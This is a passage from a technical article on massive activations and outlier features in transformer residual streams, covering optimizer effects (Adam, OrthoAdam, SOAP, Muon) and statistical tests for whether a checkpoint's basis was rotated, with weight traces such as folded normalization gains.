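Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) made the comparison in *From Attention to Activation*, using a GPT-2-style model with 130 million parameters. They also built OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient with a fixed random matrix, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates and rotates the step back. The stored weights stay in their usual basis, but Adam's averages no longer correspond to individual coordinates in that basis.

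Two other components matter in these runs. "One gain" means that each normalization layer has a single multiplier. Softmax-1 replaces the ordinary softmax in attention, which forces each head's weights to sum to 1. With ordinary softmax, a head must put weight somewhere even when no token is relevant, and it usually goes to the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. Softmax-1 adds 1 to the denominator, so all of a head's weights can be near zero.

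| Optimizer | Gains | Attention | Perplexity | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | one | softmax-1 | 26.6 | 140.0 |
| RMSProp | one | softmax-1 | 27.4 | 70.5 |
| SGD with momentum | one | softmax-1 | 25.3 | 5.0 |
| SGD without momentum | one | softmax-1 | 33.4 | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | one | softmax-1 | 26.8 | 3.0 |
| OrthoAdam | one | ordinary | 27.3 | 323.0 |
| OrthoAdam | per coordinate | softmax-1 | 26.7 | 380.9 |

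RMSProp is essentially Adam without the averaging of gradients. It still divides by the root of the average squared gradient and still produces outliers. SGD ran for eight times as many steps as the other optimizers. SGD with momentum reached the best perplexity of all, so its low kurtosis is not just a result of poor training.

OrthoAdam removes the outliers only in combination with softmax-1 and a single gain. When either of the usual components is restored, as in the last two rows, kurtosis is higher than in the Adam run at the top of the table.

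Longer runs of the same size, all with one gain, help to separate the effects, because Kaul and colleagues reported the first token separately.

| Changes to the standard recipe | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 514.9 | 141.5 |
| Softmax-1 | 175.4 | 144.2 |
| OrthoAdam | 446.4 | 20.2 |
| Both | 10.1 | 7.3 |

OrthoAdam mostly removed the outliers on ordinary tokens, while softmax-1 mostly reduced the spike on the first token. This fits the earlier observation that outlier features and massive activations occupy different coordinates. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the two changes together reduced activation kurtosis from 1,656.5 to 3.1 on the first token and from 351.9 to 3.0 on the others, with no loss in perplexity.

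The value of 446.4 is hard to reconcile with the symmetry argument. With one gain per layer and an optimizer working in random coordinates, nothing should align the first token's spike with an axis of the stream. In a Llama-style model of the same size, OrthoAdam alone had no visible effect on either figure. Perhaps some coordinate-wise operation remained in the implementation. These runs support Adam as a major cause, but don't show that it is the only one.

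The 350-million-parameter version with both changes also shows that activation size alone is a poor criterion. Its largest first-token activations averaged 388 across layers, yet its kurtosis was 3.1.

### Learning rate, adaptivity and normalization

*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) reports that lowering Adam's peak learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 reduced outliers without slowing learning. Raising ε had the same effect. When ε is large compared with √v̂ᵢ, it dominates the denominator of Adam's update, and the steps become more like SGD's.

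They also tried SOAP, an optimizer that runs Adam in a rotated basis derived from the gradients. This basis rotates with the gradients, so the original axes lose their influence. The table gives results for a 125-million-parameter model. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it, except that the SOAP row returns to the small ε. He and colleagues compute each coordinate's root mean square over all inputs, then take a kurtosis of those values without subtracting their mean. Their measure is therefore 1, not 3, when all coordinates are equally large.

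| Training setup | Standard model | Without normalization layers |
|---|---|---|
| Default Adam | 25.6 | 3.6 |
| No dropout (random switching-off of neurons) | 46.7 | 7.1 |
| Higher learning rate | 61.4 | 12.0 |
| Larger ε | 43.6 | 6.0 |
| SOAP | 5.1 | 1.2 |

SOAP also had the lowest perplexity in both columns. The right-hand column uses a block that He and colleagues designed to work without normalization layers, with other changes to keep training stable. Adam alone is not enough to produce extreme outliers, which He and colleagues attribute to the interaction of normalization and coordinate-wise step sizes. The pattern held at 7 billion parameters, where average kurtosis exceeded 600 in the standard model and stayed below 10 in the redesigned one. But in a third architecture, with gated attention, SOAP left kurtosis at 16.7, no better than a larger ε did.

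Adam singles out coordinates more strongly in some models than in others. A model whose residual basis was never rotated may show weak signs of this because its developers chose a large ε, a low learning rate or an unusual transformer block.

### Sorting optimizers by symmetry

There is a general rule for which optimizers are equivariant. Let G be the gradient of a weight matrix whose columns correspond to the rotated coordinates. A rotation turns G into GQ, and the optimizer should then turn its update U(G) into U(G)Q. Singh proved that an update that depends only on the current gradient does this for all rotations if and only if it has the form

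U(G) = H(GGᵀ) · G

where H is some matrix computed from GGᵀ. The product GGᵀ is the same before and after rotation, since GQ(GQ)ᵀ = GQQᵀGᵀ = GGᵀ. Everything in H is therefore blind to the basis.

Muon, a newer optimizer for weight matrices, fits this form. It averages gradients into a momentum matrix M and then sets all of M's nonzero singular values to 1. Its update is (MMᵀ)^(−1/2) · M, so replacing M with MQ multiplies the update by Q. For matrices that read the stream, M becomes QᵀM, and the update is also multiplied by Qᵀ on the left. In practice, Muon approximates this update with a few steps of matrix multiplication called Newton–Schulz iteration, and those steps also commute with rotation.

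SGD, the matrix-based method Shampoo, and a variant of Adam with one shared step size for all weights are rotation-equivariant, but Adam, RMSProp, Lion, Adafactor and methods that use only the signs of gradients are not.

Singh tested this inside an attention head. A head's scores depend only on the product of its query and key weights, so both can be rotated together without changing the model's outputs. Singh trained pairs of models that differed only by such a rotation. Under SGD, the two models stayed as close as models differing by a perturbation of 10⁻⁷. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their query–key products differed by 56%. This shows that Adam depends on the axes inside a head, but the experiment didn't test the residual stream or show that Adam puts outliers on the axes.

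Training with Muon may still single out coordinates. According to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), developers typically train embeddings and biases with Adam. The embedding table starts the residual stream, so training it with Adam acts directly on the stream's coordinates. Per-coordinate norm gains also break the rotational symmetry, whichever optimizer trains them.

Adam seems to benefit from the original axes, at least in some parts of a network. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 with Adam working in randomly rotated coordinates. Training slowed by 16% when the rotation mixed all the model's weights, but mixing only the weights that feed the same output neuron did no harm. Rotating the residual stream is a far milder change than mixing all the weights, which may be why the rotated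 models of Elhage and colleagues trained as well as the baseline. That group described the stream's privileged basis as a side effect of training that the model doesn't need.

### How a coordinate stays large

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) follows individual coordinates through training, both in small models trained for the study and in Pythia, EleutherAI's family of open models. Pythia includes checkpoints from throughout training and several runs with different random seeds.

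The winning coordinates change with the seed. In three runs of Pythia-410m, the three largest coordinates at the sink token were

- 357, 130 and 966,
- 110, 345 and 27,
- 424, 584 and 216.

The architecture therefore doesn't single out particular positions. In the default run, the eventual top three positions were already ahead of the rest by about step 4,000 of 143,000, and they stayed ahead.

McClendon and colleagues also asked what keeps these coordinates large despite weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights towards zero. Let w be the weights that write to a coordinate and g their gradient. They define

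G = −⟨w, g⟩ / ‖w‖²

which is the rate at which the loss alone would enlarge w, as a fraction of its size. The coordinate grows if G exceeds the decay coefficient λ and shrinks otherwise. For the large coordinates in Pythia, G was around 0.0001, far below λ = 0.01, so the raw gradient could not have sustained them. After Adam's division by √v̂, it was above 0.01. For randomly chosen coordinates it remained near zero.

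This is the boost from the two-weight example. A small, persistent gradient has a small average square, and Adam magnifies the gradient by dividing it by the root of that average. This also suggests why a spike would settle on an axis, where noise from the rest of the stream does not inflate the denominators, but that is an inference they did not test by measurement. Their measurements also don't explain which coordinates stay large. Some large coordinates later collapsed, even though the force on them looked much like the force on those that stayed large.

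### Artifact or function?

Researchers disagree about whether massive activations are an accident of training or do something useful. The argument for an accident is that one can often shrink them with little or no harm to the model, for example by training with OrthoAdam and softmax-1. Researchers who think they are useful point to the attention sink, which lets a head with nothing to contribute attend to a token where it has little effect, and which may prevent excessive mixing of information between tokens in deep models. Another proposal is that a large first token protects training from large gradients. Many later tokens attend to the first token, so many gradients flow back to it, and normalization divides these gradients by the token's overall size.

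In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, Vemula tested whether spikes arise because one stream has to serve as both scratchpad and answer. The new architecture had a scratch stream that layers could overwrite and an answer stream that they could only add to. The spike formed again inside a protected part of the stream.

In the 290-million-parameter version, the largest coordinate of the answer stream was 7.0 times the median, compared with 28.3 in a standard model. But it was more concentrated on the first token, where it was 3.36 times its average size, compared with 1.01 in the standard model. The same coordinate, number 22, also dominated the scratch stream. A penalty on writing to the answer stream should have discouraged a permanent outlier, but when Vemula made the penalty six times stronger, the coordinate became the largest in 96% of layers instead of 58%.

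Vemula takes this as evidence that the model needs the spike. It does count against one explanation, the overloaded stream. But all the models used the same optimizer, so the experiment can't show whether the spike would have aligned with a coordinate without Adam. The models were also small, and the standard one barely concentrated its outlier on the first token.

*Which the Eye Fears* (Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that the massive coordinates serve a function. In three Llama-style models and one Qwen3 model, most matrices that read the stream have unusually small weights for these coordinates, while the matrices that write to it do not. Layers can therefore add to a spike but barely respond to it, so nothing pushes it back down. The team then retrained a 1.28-billion-parameter model with value matrices constrained to respond to every direction. Perplexity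 barely changed, from 14.21 to 14.24. The spikes shrank but remained, and other matrices became less responsive to them instead.

### A dominant direction and an axis

Much of this dispute goes away if one separates two questions: why one direction of the stream becomes so dominant, and why that direction coincides with a coordinate. Write a token's stream as

h = αu + z

where u is a direction of length one, α is large and z is the rest. If u is a coordinate axis, a single entry of h is enormous and kurtosis is close to d. If u is a random direction, every coordinate gets a share of around α/√d and kurtosis is about 3. The length of h is roughly the same in both cases.

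A spike's function can explain the large α. The attention sink and the protection from gradients both depend on the token's whole vector, and McClendon and colleagues confirmed this for gradients. When they removed large coordinates one at a time, the gradient at the first token was inversely proportional to the overall size of the remaining vector, and the largest coordinate had no special role. They consider the functional and training accounts compatible.

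Rotating a model with one gain per normalization layer gives an equally good model, so function alone cannot explain why training favors particular coordinates. Per-coordinate gains weaken this argument, because a gain can turn down a spike without affecting anything else if the spike has a coordinate to itself. In a small model that McClendon and colleagues trained, the gain on the largest coordinate fell to 0.69, while the median was about 1.25. The ability to turn down a spike separately may be why outliers came back when Kaul and colleagues combined OrthoAdam with per-coordinate gains.

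*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) notes that a massive activation makes one token's vector much longer than the others, which gives the matrix of hidden states (one row per token) a dominant singular value. Rotation doesn't change singular values, so an examiner can use a dominant one to detect a massive activation, but not to tell whether it is still on its original axis.

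### How much of the basis is privileged?

The trained basis may differ from a random one only in a few spikes, or most of its coordinates may be distinctive. Comparing models trained from different seeds might show which is true. Their bases should differ only by a signed permutation if training ties the same features to individual axes each time, and by something like a random rotation if the axes are mostly arbitrary.

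*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine Pythia-70m models in this way. For each pair, McCann ran both models on the same text and computed the rotation R that best maps one model's activations onto the other's (a Procrustes fit). These rotations looked uniformly random. Their average distance from the identity matrix was 31.99, compared with √(2 · 512) = 32.00 for a random rotation of 512 coordinates, and their eigenvalues were spread around the unit circle as those of random rotations are.

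Neither test can distinguish a random rotation from a random reordering of the coordinates. The squared distance from the identity is 2d − 2 · trace(R), and the trace of a random signed permutation is zero on average, so its typical distance is also about 32. The eigenvalue test doesn't separate them either, because a cycle of k coordinates has k eigenvalues evenly spaced around the unit circle, and a random permutation of 512 coordinates has only about seven cycles on average. If each seed put the features in a different order, both results could look just as random even if every axis were privileged.

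McCann's third figure, the distance from R to the nearest permutation, is more informative. It was 29.6, about the same as the distance from a random matrix to its nearest permutation. If the two bases differed only by reordering, the distance would be 0. If signs were also flipped at random, the nearest plain permutation would match about half the coordinates, and the distance would be about 22.6. So the models clearly do not share most of their axes.

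A few shared axes would barely change the distance, though. The squared distance to a permutation is 2d − 2S, where S is the sum of the matched entries of R, so a distance of 29.6 means that S is about 74. Three perfectly matched coordinates, as many as in the leading group in Pythia-410m, would lower the distance only to about 29.5. Fifty would lower it to 28 or 29, depending on the signs. The result is therefore compatible with a few special coordinates or with none.

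The inference has two further gaps. First, the comparison detects only axes with the same content in both models. Each model could have hundreds of meaningful coordinates of its own, and R would still look random if the two sets had little in common. McCann's results are consistent with this, since the average correlation between corresponding features in two Pythia models was only 0.25 to 0.44 after the best rotation. Second, the data barely constrain R in directions where the activations hardly vary.

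Measurements within single models better support the idea that only a few coordinates matter, at least on the first token. In Pythia-410m, the top three coordinates accounted for 55% of the sink token's squared length at step 16,000 and 99% at the end of training. The evidence is less clear-cut for ordinary tokens, since the model of Elhage and colleagues has 20 to 60 outlier coordinates per layer.

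A more direct check needs only one model. After removing the known outlier coordinates, one can compare the kurtosis of the rest before and after a random rotation. A clear drop would mean that the preferred basis extends beyond the outliers. No drop would be weaker evidence that it does not, because coordinates can carry individual features and still have a kurtosis of 3 if those features are Gaussian, as Elhage and colleagues note.

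## What does a rotation do to these marks, and how can that be turned into a test?

A random rotation makes the coordinates of any vector look like Gaussian noise, which gives an exact statistical test for a random basis. The rotation doesn't change the vector's length, so an examiner can still tell from the length that a token's vector had a large coordinate before the rotation.

### One spike before and after

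Kaul and colleagues model a first token as one huge coordinate plus Gaussian noise. Suppose d is 4,096, the huge coordinate is 1,000 and the noise has standard deviation 1. The numbers in this example come from the model, not from measurements.

The squared length is about 1,000² + 4,096 = 1,004,096, so the length is about 1,002. The spike accounts for 99.6% of the squared length and practically all of the fourth powers, which gives

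κ ≈ d · 1,000⁴ / 1,004,096² ≈ 4,063

The full formula of Kaul and colleagues, which also subtracts the mean, gives 4,061. The ceiling at this width is close to 4,096.

A random rotation moves the vector to a uniformly random point on the sphere of radius 1,002. Drawing 4,096 independent Gaussian numbers and rescaling them to length 1,002 produces such a point, so the rotated coordinates behave like a Gaussian sample with standard deviation 1,002/64 ≈ 15.7.

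- The typical coordinate is about 16, and the median magnitude is 10.6.
- The largest of 4,096 Gaussian magnitudes averages about 3.8 standard deviations, which is about 60 here. In nine rotations out of ten it falls between 53 and 68.
- Kurtosis averages 3(d − 1)/(d + 1), or 2.999, with a standard deviation of about √(24/d) ≈ 0.08.

After a random rotation, κ has the same distribution for any nonzero vector of this width, whether the vector was spiky or flat before.

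A Hadamard rotation instead turns the spike into +15.6 or −15.6 in every coordinate, and the noise still has standard deviation 1. With a = 1,000/64 = 15.625 and equal numbers of plus and minus signs,

κ = (a⁴ + 6a² + 3) / (a² + 1)² = 61,072 / 60,094 ≈ 1.02

Kurtosis cannot fall below 1, the value for coordinates that all have the same magnitude, half of them positive and half negative.

| | Original | Random rotation | Hadamard rotation |
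|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1,002 | 1,002 | 1,002 |
| Median magnitude | 0.7 | 10.6 | 15.6 |
| Largest magnitude | 1,000 | about 60 | about 19 |
| Largest divided by median | 1,480 | 5.7 | 1.2 |
| Kurtosis | 4,061 | 3.00 ± 0.08 | 1.02 |

Kaul and colleagues derive a kurtosis of 3 after a suitable rotation and suggest Hadamard matrices as one way to build that rotation. They assume that the spike adds the same positive amount to every coordinate, so subtracting the mean removes it and leaves only noise. A Hadamard matrix built by doubling has only one row with all signs equal, and a spike in any coordinate other than the matching one gives a kurtosis of 1.02.

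To avoid this exception, an examiner can leave out the mean:

κ₀ = d · Σ hᵢ⁴ / (Σ hᵢ²)²

For a spike, κ₀ and κ are nearly equal before the rotation. After a Hadamard rotation, κ₀ is about 1.02 no matter which coordinate held the spike.

### Kurtosis below 3

Most real first tokens have more than one spike. In *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly*, Czakó, Kertész and Szénási (2025) worked out how a Hadamard rotation combines several spikes. Each new coordinate is the sum of the spikes, each with a plus or minus sign, divided by √d, plus noise. With k spikes, the magnitudes fall into up to 2^(k−1) clusters. The spikes in Llama 3.1 8B, −300.5 and −275, would give magnitudes near 9.0 in half the coordinates and near 0.4 in the other half, with some spread from the rest of the stream.

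Czakó and colleagues saw such clusters in LLaMA2-7B, at one magnitude in the second block and at two in the second-to-last. They rotated the inputs to the down-projection matrices, so their result confirms the arithmetic for the MLP's inner neurons rather than for the residual stream.

Two equally common Gaussian clusters of the same width have separate peaks only when their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. *SignRot* (2026) applies this condition to Hadamard rotations. For a single spike to meet it, the spike must exceed √d times the noise, or 64 in the example, so a spike of 1,000 gives two clearly separate clusters.

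There is also a simple formula for the kurtosis. If one flips the signs of the old coordinates at random before the Hadamard rotation, the average fourth power of a new coordinate is

[3(Σ hᵢ²)² − 2 Σ hᵢ⁴] / d²

and κ₀ after the rotation is therefore, on average,

κ₀(after) = 3 − 2κ₀(before)/d

With one or two spikes and nothing else, this holds for every choice of signs. The table applies this result to the first-token spikes described earlier. The last column is a prediction, since no published study appears to have measured it.

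| Model | Kurtosis before | After a random rotation | After a Hadamard rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,550 | 3.0 | 1.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,060 | 3.0 | 1.99 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2,110 | 3.0 | 1.82 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 3,180 | 3.0 | 1.76 |

The signature weakens as the number of spikes grows. Ten equal spikes give 2.8, less than three standard deviations below 3 at d = 4,096.

On ordinary tokens it is nearly absent. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) reports statistics for Hadamard-rotated models, excluding the attention-sink token. At the input to Llama 3.2 3B's gate and up matrices, the largest coordinate averaged 3.73 times the root mean square, about the same as for a Gaussian vector of that width (3,072), and excess kurtosis was 0.00. At the input to Qwen3-8B's attention matrices, excess kurtosis was −0.13. If the formula explains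 this small deficit, the average κ₀ before rotation was around 270.

In the same data, the Hadamard rotation of Qwen3-4B's MLP was incomplete. The MLP's inner width doesn't suit a full rotation, so neurons were mixed only within blocks, and excess kurtosis stayed at 5.86. A residual stream rotated block by block could likewise keep part of its original mark.

An examiner who wants to distinguish a Hadamard rotation from a random one should therefore look at the tokens with massive activations. In *DFRot* (2024), Xiang and Zhang found the same contrast when they quantized LLaMA2-7B's weights, activations and attention cache to 4 bits. Perplexity was 7.96 after a random rotation and 6.27 after a Hadamard rotation. When they kept only the massive-activation tokens in 16 bits, often fewer than one token in a thousand, perplexity was 6.17 with either rotation. In the worked example, four-bit levels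 have to extend to 60 after a random rotation but only to 19 after a Hadamard one, which suggests why the random rotation led to higher perplexity.

Learned rotations can also push kurtosis below 3. *KurTail* (2025) optimizes a rotation to bring activations closer to a uniform distribution, whose kurtosis is 1.8. *DartQuant* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has the same target but minimizes the sum of exp(−|xᵢ|), which pushes small values away from zero. It reports that minimizing kurtosis directly was slow because randomly rotated activations are already close to Gaussian. *ConQuR* (2026) aligns activations with the corners of a hypercube, where all coordinates have equal magnitude and κ₀ is 1. A value well below 3 therefore suggests a deliberately chosen rotation, but doesn't show which method produced it.

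### A huge token with no huge coordinate

Let H be the matrix of recorded activations, with one row per token. A rotation turns H into HQ, and

(HQ)(HQ)ᵀ = HQQᵀHᵀ = HHᵀ

A rotation Q leaves HHᵀ unchanged. Its entries are the inner products between tokens, so all lengths, distances and angles stay the same, as do the singular values of H. A dominant direction u becomes uQ and remains equally dominant.

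Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, one with a vector like the spike vector and 99 with vectors of only noise. The noise vectors have length about 64, so the first token's vector is almost 16 times as long. The largest singular value of H is about 1,002, and the others lie between roughly 54 and 74. Rotation doesn't change any of these numbers.

A rotation changes how the long token's length is distributed across coordinates. In the original basis, the largest coordinate is 99.8% of the vector's length. After a random rotation it is about 6%, and after a Hadamard rotation about 2%. A rotated massive activation therefore looks like a token that is far longer than its neighbors but has coordinates that are all of ordinary size relative to that length.

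The absolute size of the coordinates can be misleading. Qwen2.5 7B's two spikes, −9,057 and −5,757, give its first token's vector a length of at least 10,700. After a random rotation, a typical coordinate would be about 180 and the largest about 680, so many would still exceed 100. But the ratio of the largest to the median would be between 5 and 6, far below the factor of 1,000 required for a massive activation.

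Measurements on real models agree with the first half of this pattern. Elhage and colleagues found the drop to 3, and *SpinQuant* reports kurtosis above 200 in many layers of LLaMA-2 7B before a random rotation and about 3 in every layer after it. The pattern doesn't prove that a model was rotated after training, though, because the 350-million-parameter model that Kaul and colleagues trained with OrthoAdam and softmax-1 also shows it.

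### The randomization test

The null hypothesis is that the residual basis is random relative to what the model computes. That is, the activations are H = H₀R, where H₀ is those activations in some other basis and R is a random rotation independent of H₀. If so, applying another random rotation should make no systematic difference, but if the model still has its training basis, a random rotation should destroy the spikes.

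The test has four steps.

1. Choose the prompts and a statistic S before looking at the results. One possibility is to take the median first-token κ₀ over prompts in each block, then the largest of these medians over all blocks.
2. Run the model and record the raw residual stream. Stack the vectors from all tokens and blocks as the rows of H.
3. Draw T independent random rotations Q₁, …, Q_T, and compute S(HQ₁), …, S(HQ_T). Each Q must rotate all the rows together.
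4. Count how many copies have a statistic at least as large as the observed one, and compute

p = (1 + number of t with S(HQₜ) ≥ S(H)) / (T + 1)

With T = 999, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. The spike vector would reach it, because its S would be 4,061 and the copies' values would range from about 2.8 to 3.3. To look for a Hadamard or learned rotation as well, the examiner counts the copies with a statistic at least as small as the observed one, computes a second p-value in the same way, and doubles the smaller of the two.

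### Why the p-value is exact

Under the null hypothesis, the observed activations and the copies are

H₀R, H₀RQ₁, …, H₀RQ_T

For any fixed R, each RQₜ is uniformly random, because multiplying a uniformly random rotation by a fixed rotation gives another uniformly random rotation. The RQₜ are also independent of each other, because the Qₜ are. Their joint distribution is the same for every R, so R, RQ₁, …, RQ_T are T + 1 independent, uniformly random rotations.

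The T + 1 values of S are therefore exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Ties have probability zero for a statistic like this one, so the observed value is equally likely to have any rank, and p is equally likely to be any of 1/(T + 1), 2/(T + 1), ..., 1. When T is 999, the chance that p is at most 0.05 is exactly 0.05 for any model, any prompts and any statistic without ties, so a poor choice of statistic can make the test weak but not invalid.

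Zhu and colleagues use exchangeable copies in the same way to test whether two models are independent. They reorder one model's hidden units many times, compare each reordered copy with the second model, and rank the original model's result among those of the copies. Their proof requires that training treat all hidden units alike. The rotation test needs no assumption about training, because its null hypothesis is that the basis is random.

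The 1 in the numerator counts the observed activations as one of the T + 1 versions. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, warn that omitting it allows p-values of zero and too many false rejections, especially across many tests. They also stress that the transformations must form a group, meaning that combining two of them, or undoing one, always gives another transformation in the set. *Limitations of Randomization Tests in Finite Samples* (2025) finds this requirement both necessary and sufficient for the key step in the usual proof.

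If an examiner saved time by making the copies with randomized Hadamard matrices, the copies would not have the same distribution as a suspect model that already had a Hadamard rotation, because Hadamard rotations, unlike rotations in general, do not form a group. The suspect model's first token would have a kurtosis near 1.02, and a second Hadamard rotation with fresh signs in between would usually bring it back to about 3. Without fresh signs, applying the same Hadamard matrix built by doubling a second time would undo the rotation and restore the spike.

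The copies HQ can be generated without building a full rotation, because their distribution depends on H only through HHᵀ. If H has n linearly independent rows and n is at most d, we can write H = LU, where L is an n × n matrix and U has orthonormal rows. Each copy is then L times a new random set of n orthonormal rows. When n is a few hundred, generating these rows takes much less computation than generating a full 4,096 × 4,096 rotation.

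For a single large coordinate, an examiner can skip the copies entirely. If a coordinate holds a share c of a token's squared length, the probability that a random rotation would give any coordinate of that token such a share is at most

d · (1 − c)^((d − 1)/2)

With d = 4,096 and c = 1%, the bound is about 5 in a million, even though such a coordinate is only 6.4 times the root mean square. For the spike in the worked example, the bound is below 10⁻⁴⁸⁰⁰, so the p-value of 0.001 from 999 copies greatly understates the evidence.

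### A thousand prompts can amount to one observation

Massive activations hardly vary between prompts, so the first-token activations from 1,000 prompts are nearly identical vectors, and they remain nearly identical after a rotation. If one of them happens to have a kurtosis of 3.08 after the rotation, the others will be close to 3.08 too.

The standard deviation of κ is about 0.08 for one token, and the uncertainty of the average over 1,000 tokens is still close to 0.08 because the tokens are not independent. Dividing by √1,000 as if they were would wrongly give a standard error of 0.0024. An average of 3.08 would then seem to be more than 30 standard errors from 3, although about one random rotation in seven gives an average at least that high.

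In *Understanding LLM Quantization through Activation-Guided Compensation and Orthogonal Residuals*, Narita and Sato (2026) analyze persistent outliers with the same simplification, representing the outlier coordinates by one vector shared by all tokens. One random choice of signs in a Hadamard rotation then determines how these outliers add up for every token, so averaging over more tokens does not offset an unlucky choice.

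Blocks are not independent either, because a spike often persists almost unchanged through the middle of the model. The randomization test accounts for this dependence as long as each Q rotates every token and block together. If each token got a separate rotation, the copies would lose the direction that the tokens share, so their averages would vary too little and the p-value would be invalid.

The bound for single coordinates needs only a small correction, which is to multiply it by the number of vectors examined. The corrected bound holds even if the vectors are very similar. With 100 vectors and c = 1%, it is about 0.0005.

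### High kurtosis is evidence, low kurtosis is a question

A small p-value with high kurtosis is strong evidence against a random rotation of the whole residual stream as the last step, since only one randomly rotated checkpoint in 1,000 would get a p-value of 0.001 or lower. Somebody could still have mixed only coordinates without spikes, or rotated the model and then deliberately put large coordinates back.

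A large p-value doesn't show that someone rotated the checkpoint, because the null hypothesis can be true without a rotation after training. It holds exactly for a model with Gaussian initial weights and one gain per normalization layer, trained with a rotation-equivariant optimizer, so no statistic can distinguish such a model from a randomly rotated copy. Elhage and colleagues' shared-rotation model is another example.

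The test can also miss a preferred basis if the features on its axes are Gaussian or if none of the recorded tokens have spikes.

The test's exactness limits only how often it would mistake a randomly rotated checkpoint for an unrotated one. An unrotated model could still look rotated, and how often that happens depends on how real models are trained.

Low kurtosis with a small p-value is stronger evidence of a rotation than a kurtosis of 3. A kurtosis of 1.8 on the first token refutes a uniformly random basis as firmly as a kurtosis of 2,000 does, but it deviates in the direction that a Hadamard or learned rotation would produce. It still doesn't show who applied the rotation or whether it came after training.

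### Signed permutations leave no trace in this test

A signed permutation doesn't change the sums of hᵢ² and hᵢ⁴, so κ₀ stays the same. Ordinary κ can change slightly, because sign flips alter the mean. If someone moved Llama 3.1 8B's spikes from coordinates 788 and 1384 to coordinates 5 and 2000, the test would still give a high kurtosis and a small p-value.

An examiner with only one checkpoint cannot detect that its coordinates have been reordered, whatever statistic they use. Neither Adam nor the usual random initialization depends on the order or signs of the coordinates, so training a model with RMSNorm is just as likely to produce the reordered checkpoint as the original. Detecting the reordering requires a reference model or something else that records the old order, such as an adapter built for the original coordinates.

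### The MLP neurons as an internal control

When the residual stream looks random, the MLP's inner neurons can help the examiner tell whether the model ever had these marks, because rotating the stream doesn't affect those neurons. If the model has an extra Hadamard step inside the MLP, as in *QuaRot* (Ashkboos et al.), the examiner should record the neurons before that step.

In an ordinary model these neurons have extreme values of their own. In LLaMA2-7B, Czakó and colleagues found massive outliers almost exclusively in the inputs to the down matrices, with values above 1,000 in the second and second-to-last blocks. If one such value dominates a token's 11,008 neuron values, κ₀ along the neuron axis is close to 11,008, and no rotation of the residual stream would change it.

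The control compares this value with κ₀ of the residual stream on the same tokens. The readings below are derivations, and no published study appears to have tested them on rotated checkpoints.

| Residual stream | Inner neurons | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The original basis, possibly reordered |
| About 3 | High | A random rotation, or training that left no marks in the stream |
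| Well below 3 | High | A Hadamard or learned rotation |
| About 3 | Low | Little evidence, since this model may never have had strong marks |

Along the neuron axis, only κ₀ values in the hundreds or thousands suggest real outliers, because a gated MLP with random weights would already have a κ₀ of around 18. If the gate and up inputs are independent Gaussians and the gate uses ReLU, κ₀ of their product is (3 · 3/2) / (1/2)² = 18. SiLU gives values of the same order.

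Even the extreme neurons do not have to come from Adam. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explains that such an operation makes features more likely to line up with neurons. A model trained with SGD or OrthoAdam might therefore also have a few extreme neurons and a residual stream with a kurtosis of 3, so the second row of the table has two possible interpretations. Distinguishing them would require measuring the neurons of models trained with different optimizers. Until then, the control mainly shows that the examiner's prompts trigger massive activations and that the model has neurons capable of writing them.

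## What other traces does a rotation leave in the weights?

An examiner can also look for signs of a rotation without running the model. Folding the norm gains leaves unusual gain values in the file and makes previously identical matrices differ. Mixing the coordinates destroys exact zeros and patterns left by number formats. Some of these traces are trivial to remove, but others can be removed only by changing what the model computes.

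### Norm gains

After folding, software that expects a list of gains in every normalization layer needs a list of ones. A folded copy of Llama 3.1 8B would have 65 such lists, or 266,240 ones. (The code for Gemma models adds 1 to each stored gain, so a folded list there would consist of zeros.)

Trained gains look very different. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) examined 16 language models from nine families and found that gains tend to grow with depth. In LLaMA-2 7B, the gains of about 99% of coordinates follow nearly the same curve across layers, while those of the other 1%, around 40 coordinates, do not.

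Typical gains depend on the model. According to Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, gains in many language models are mostly positive and often lie roughly between 0 and 1. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports gains of about 2 in models with linear attention, a variant that needs less computation, and gains that often reach about 100 in models with ordinary attention. An examiner should therefore look for variation between coordinates rather than a particular value.

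Some repetition among gains is normal. The 16-bit format bfloat16 has only 128 values between 0.25 and 0.5, so a list of several thousand gains in that range must contain many repeats. This may explain why Sweeney found up to 345 coordinates sharing the same gain within a single layer.

Gains that all equal 1 are evidence of folding, but not necessarily of rotation, and some models never had gains. In *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama-style model without gains, and its final loss was only 0.015 higher after they retuned the learning rate. Models such as Qwen3 also normalize the queries and keys inside attention heads, using gains that a rotation of the residual stream does not affect. If these query and key gains vary while all the others equal 1, someone probably folded the others after training.

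Gemma 3 is harder to rotate because it also normalizes the output of each attention and MLP layer before adding it to the stream, and no matrix follows these norms to absorb their gains. An exact rotation would have to replace each list of gains g with the full matrix Qᵀ diag(g) Q. A file in the standard Gemma 3 layout therefore cannot be an exact copy of another such model with its coordinates mixed, unless two coordinates share the same output gains in every layer. Someone could still make an approximate copy and retrain it.

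### Invented gains

In a Llama-style model, a copier can easily get rid of the ones. Zhu and colleagues show that any nonzero numbers can serve as gains if the next matrix compensates for them. With invented gains g′, a reading matrix becomes

W′ = diag(1/g′) · Qᵀ · diag(g) · W

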